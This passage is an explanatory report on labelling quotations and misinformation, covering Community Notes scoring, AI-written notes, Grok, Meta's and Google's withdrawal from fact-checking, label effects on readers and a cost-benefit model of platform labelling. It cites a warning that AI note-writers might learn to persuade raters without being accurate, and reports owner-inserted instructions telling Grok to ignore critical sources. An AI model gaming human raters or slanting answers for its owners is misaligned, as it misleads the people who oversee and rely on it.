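| | Helpfulness score *i*ₙ | Viewpoint *f*ₙ | Rating from users at +0.5 | Rating from users at −0.5 | Average if 90% are at +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
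| Broadly accepted note | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The partisan note would win a simple vote, but only the other note has a high enough score to appear. This scoring protects the system from a one-sided crowd, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and a correct note about a quotation that one side badly wants to believe may never appear.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90% had not reached the public. For those that did, the average wait had fallen from over 100 days in 2022 to about two weeks in 2025, which is still too long for a post that spreads in an afternoon. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of the post, because much of the sharing had already happened.

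In 2025 X began letting outside developers' AI programs write notes, while people continued to rate them. Forethought estimates that a good model could write a note for between one and ten cents. At ten cents, a note on a post with 10,000 readers would cost a thousandth of a cent per reader. Forethought also suggests training a second model to predict which notes readers will find helpful, so that notes could appear before people have rated them.

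That would remove much of the delay, but also the human check that made the notes credible. Li and colleagues (2025), who with researchers at X proposed that AI write notes and humans rate them, warned that AI might learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate. They also worried that too many notes would overwhelm the raters. For quotations, a developer could reduce the first risk by requiring every note to link to a recording or transcript and having a program check the quoted words against it.

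X's chatbot Grok is even faster. A user tags it under a post, asks whether the post is true, and gets a public reply within minutes, which nobody rates before it appears. Professional fact-checkers often disagreed with its verdicts in the study by Renault and colleagues. Breaking news is especially difficult. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 and found that Grok gave contradictory answers about the same AI-generated video of a wrecked airport.

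A citation beside a chatbot's answer is also a kind of label, because it suggests that the source supports the answer. Many of these citations are faulty and readers seldom open them, so an answer can look checked when it isn't.

### Why Meta and Google withdrew

Meta began paying outside organisations to check posts in 2016. When they rated a post false, Meta attached a warning and showed it to fewer people. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and introduce its own version of Community Notes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called fact-checkers "too politically biased." Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, argued that their own views had influenced what they chose to check, and that Meta had attached warnings to too much ordinary political speech and reduced its reach.

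The International Fact-Checking Network, whose members had done much of the work, replied in an open letter that Meta had required them to follow strict rules on nonpartisanship. It added that they had never removed a post, since Meta alone decided what happened after a rating. The second point weakens the complaint about censorship considerably, because Meta could have kept the warnings and stopped reducing the posts' reach. Kaplan's point about selection is harder to dismiss, because fact-checkers can be unfair in which politicians they check even if every verdict is right.

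Fact-checkers' warning labels still influence people who distrust fact-checkers. Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with over 14,000 people and found that warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% on average, and by 13% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

Google's withdrawal attracted less attention. Publishers of fact-checks had long added ClaimReview to their pages, a machine-readable summary of the claim, who made it and the verdict. Google used this to show a short fact-check in its search results. In June 2025 it announced that it would drop this display and several others, saying that people seldom used them and that they no longer added much value. Five months earlier, as Axios reported, Google had told the EU that building fact-checks into its search rankings and YouTube "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services."

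Fact-checkers objected to losing the display because it had shown people corrections while they were looking up a rumour. Google kept Fact Check Explorer, a separate search tool for fact-checks, but people will use it only if they already doubt a claim. The loss matters especially for quotations because ClaimReview is one of the few widely used formats that record who is supposed to have said something.

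### What labels do to readers

A correct label can still fail if readers respond to it badly. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested this with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-check, some saw ChatGPT's, some could click to see ChatGPT's, and some saw one written by a person.

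The researchers had asked ChatGPT whether each headline was likely to be true. It used GPT-3.5, a very old model by now, and had no web search. It correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but it confirmed only three of the true ones. This table shows how people who saw its answers differed from those who saw no fact-check, in percentage points:

| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Belief | Willingness to share |
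|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No clear change | +11 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | No clear change | No clear change |
| True | False | 4 | −13 | No clear change |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9 | +10 |
| False | False | 18 | No clear change | No clear change |

The wrong answers did harm. More surprisingly, people became more likely to believe a false headline when ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer. They may have taken "it is possible" as mild support. Only two headlines fall into this category, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even so, a "not found" label needs to list where the verifier looked, or readers may take it as a weak "yes."

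DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's answers did not significantly change it. The human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed so few true headlines that it could hardly have matched that increase.

The comparison with human fact-checkers is also less fair than it looks. The human fact-checks were always right, and participants didn't know who had written them but knew that ChatGPT had written the others. The team also added the human fact-checks in 2024, a year after testing the group without fact-checks, and by then some participants may have recognised the true headlines as old news. A current model with web search would confirm more true headlines, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to errors and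 uncertainty than of how useful AI fact-checks are today.

People who chose to see ChatGPT's answer were 29 points more likely to believe the false headlines it had correctly rejected than those who chose not to. The answers probably didn't cause this. People may have clicked on the headlines they already believed and then ignored the correction.

Labels also affect the posts that don't have them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines carry warnings, readers may assume that the rest have passed a check. In one of their experiments, people who saw no labels were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. People who saw warnings on some false headlines were willing to share 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without.

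Warnings could therefore increase the total sharing of false headlines if too few of them are labeled. If a share *q* of false headlines carry a warning, people share 16.1*q* + 36.2(1 − *q*) percent of all false headlines. This is below 29.8%, the rate without any warnings, only when *q* is above about 32%. The real threshold is probably lower, because readers who rarely see a warning have less reason to draw conclusions from its absence. But Community Notes reaches few posts, so its effect on posts without notes matters.

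Clayton and colleagues (2020), however, found that warnings had no measurable effect on belief in unlabelled headlines. Pennycook and colleagues also found a remedy. When some true headlines were labelled "true" as well, people shared only 26.9% of the unlabelled false ones. Readers could then see that unlabelled headlines had not been checked. A platform that labels quotations could do the same by marking some as "confirmed" and the others as "not checked."

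### When it pays to label

A platform has its own reasons to label a post or leave it alone. Suppose it gains *B* from a correct "verified" label and loses *L* from a wrong one, and it believes with probability *p* that the label would be right. Labelling brings an average gain of

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Leaving the post alone has a value of zero, so the platform should label it when *p* is greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If *B* is 1 and *L* is 9, the threshold is 90%.

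Much of the loss from a wrong label falls on people outside the platform, such as the user who trusts a scammer or the politician who never said the words. If the platform bears only a third of the total loss, *L* falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold from 90% to 75%. At 80% confidence, the platform then expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2, but the expected result for everyone, including the platform, is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1. The platform therefore benefits from adding labels at between 75% and 90% confidence, even though they do more harm than good overall.

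Selling the label makes this worse. If the customer pays a fee *S* whether or not the label is right, the threshold becomes (*L* − *S*)/(*B* + *L*). With *B* at 1, *L* at 3 and a fee of 1, the threshold drops from 75% to 50%. X's badge fits this pattern quite well, since X earned money from every subscriber it approved, while other users suffered most of the harm from impersonation.

Speed has a similar effect. Suppose a platform is 85% sure of a quotation now and would be 95% sure tomorrow, when 60% of the readers will already have seen it. Waiting would reduce both the benefit and the loss to 40%, in line with the remaining audience. A platform with *L* at 3 expects 0.40 if it labels now and 0.4 × 0.80, or 0.32, if it waits, so it does better by labelling now. With the full loss of 9, labelling now is worth −0.50 and waiting is worth 0.20, so the public would be better off if the platform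 waited.

AI makes the first check cheaper, but it doesn't change who bears the consequences of mistakes. It could even increase the total number of wrong labels, because a platform can afford to label millions of posts that no person would have had time to check.

The incentives differ for warnings because a correct warning reduces sharing, and a platform that earns money from activity may gain little from that. If this smaller gain cuts *B* from 1 to 0.25 while *L* stays at 9, the threshold rises from 90% to 97%. A platform can therefore issue too many "verified" badges and too few warnings at the same time.

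A platform that had to compensate people deceived by its badges would bear more of the loss and set a higher threshold for awarding them. But it might drop warnings altogether if it feared defamation suits from people it accused of inventing quotations. Forethought considers lawsuits a real obstacle for any service that rates people's reliability, and suggests that such a service publish its method and present each rating as only the method's output.

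Political pressure can make even a correct warning bad for the platform that issues it. If a government might retaliate, *B* can be negative for posts by its allies, and the platform then does better not to label them, however certain it is that a warning is warranted. When reporters asked Donald Trump in January 2025 whether Meta's changes were a response to his threats against Zuckerberg, he answered, "Probably." His answer doesn't prove Meta's motive, but Meta had a clear incentive to avoid retaliation.

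Owners can also interfere directly. In February 2025 users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this, blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and said the company had reversed the change. Users noticed only because Grok would reveal its instructions. The same preference would have been much harder to find if a company had trained it into a model.

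Nobody has measured *B* and *L* for a real platform, so the numbers here only illustrate the direction of each effect. A company whose business depends on its reputation for accuracy might bear far more than a third of the loss. The model also assumes that a platform's confidence is well calibrated. If only 75% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right, its labels will do harm even when it uses the correct threshold.

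### Making wrong labels more costly

Published error rates would help readers judge how much to trust labels and give platforms more reason to avoid mistakes. Auditors can estimate these rates from a random sample. If they check 200 labels and find ten wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 9%. They should report "verified" labels and warnings separately, and also sample posts without labels, because a platform can keep its error rate low by labelling only the obvious cases. The error rate also depends on the share of false quotations among the posts checked, so a rate from one kind of material may not apply to another.

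The auditors have to be independent and have access to the right data. The plan that X agreed with the EU includes an outside audit, but according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), it covers changes to advertising and researchers' access to data, not the badge. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission judged the audit measures insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points, and X has six months to carry it out.

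Better access for researchers could make up for some of this. Fabbri points out that outsiders could in principle have reproduced most of the evidence against X without confidential company information. An exception is the number of seconds per review, because only X could supply the underlying figures. Regulators would need that kind of information to tell whether a label is based on a real check.

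Appeals do little to correct wrong endorsements, because the people who benefit from them have no reason to complain. A politician whose genuine quotation is labelled "false" will complain, and the platform can then correct the label. A scammer with a "verified" badge will not, and neither will a politician whose supporters are sharing a flattering quotation that the platform has wrongly confirmed. Appeals therefore give platforms more reason to avoid wrong warnings than wrong endorsements. A platform could partly correct this by letting anyone challenge a label, but it would then have to deal with organised campaigns of false challenges.

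Showing readers the evidence is probably the most useful remedy for quotations, because they can then check the label without trusting the platform. DeepMind's raters also did best on hard cases when they saw the evidence without the AI's verdict. A label could link to the moment in the recording and show a few sentences before and after the quotation. It should state what was and wasn't checked, for example "Words match the official transcript. Context not checked." Signed files and provenance tracing could supply some of the links automatically.

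This works only when there is a record to show and readers look at it. Many won't look, but a few who do can expose a wrong label to everyone else, as Grok's users exposed its instructions.
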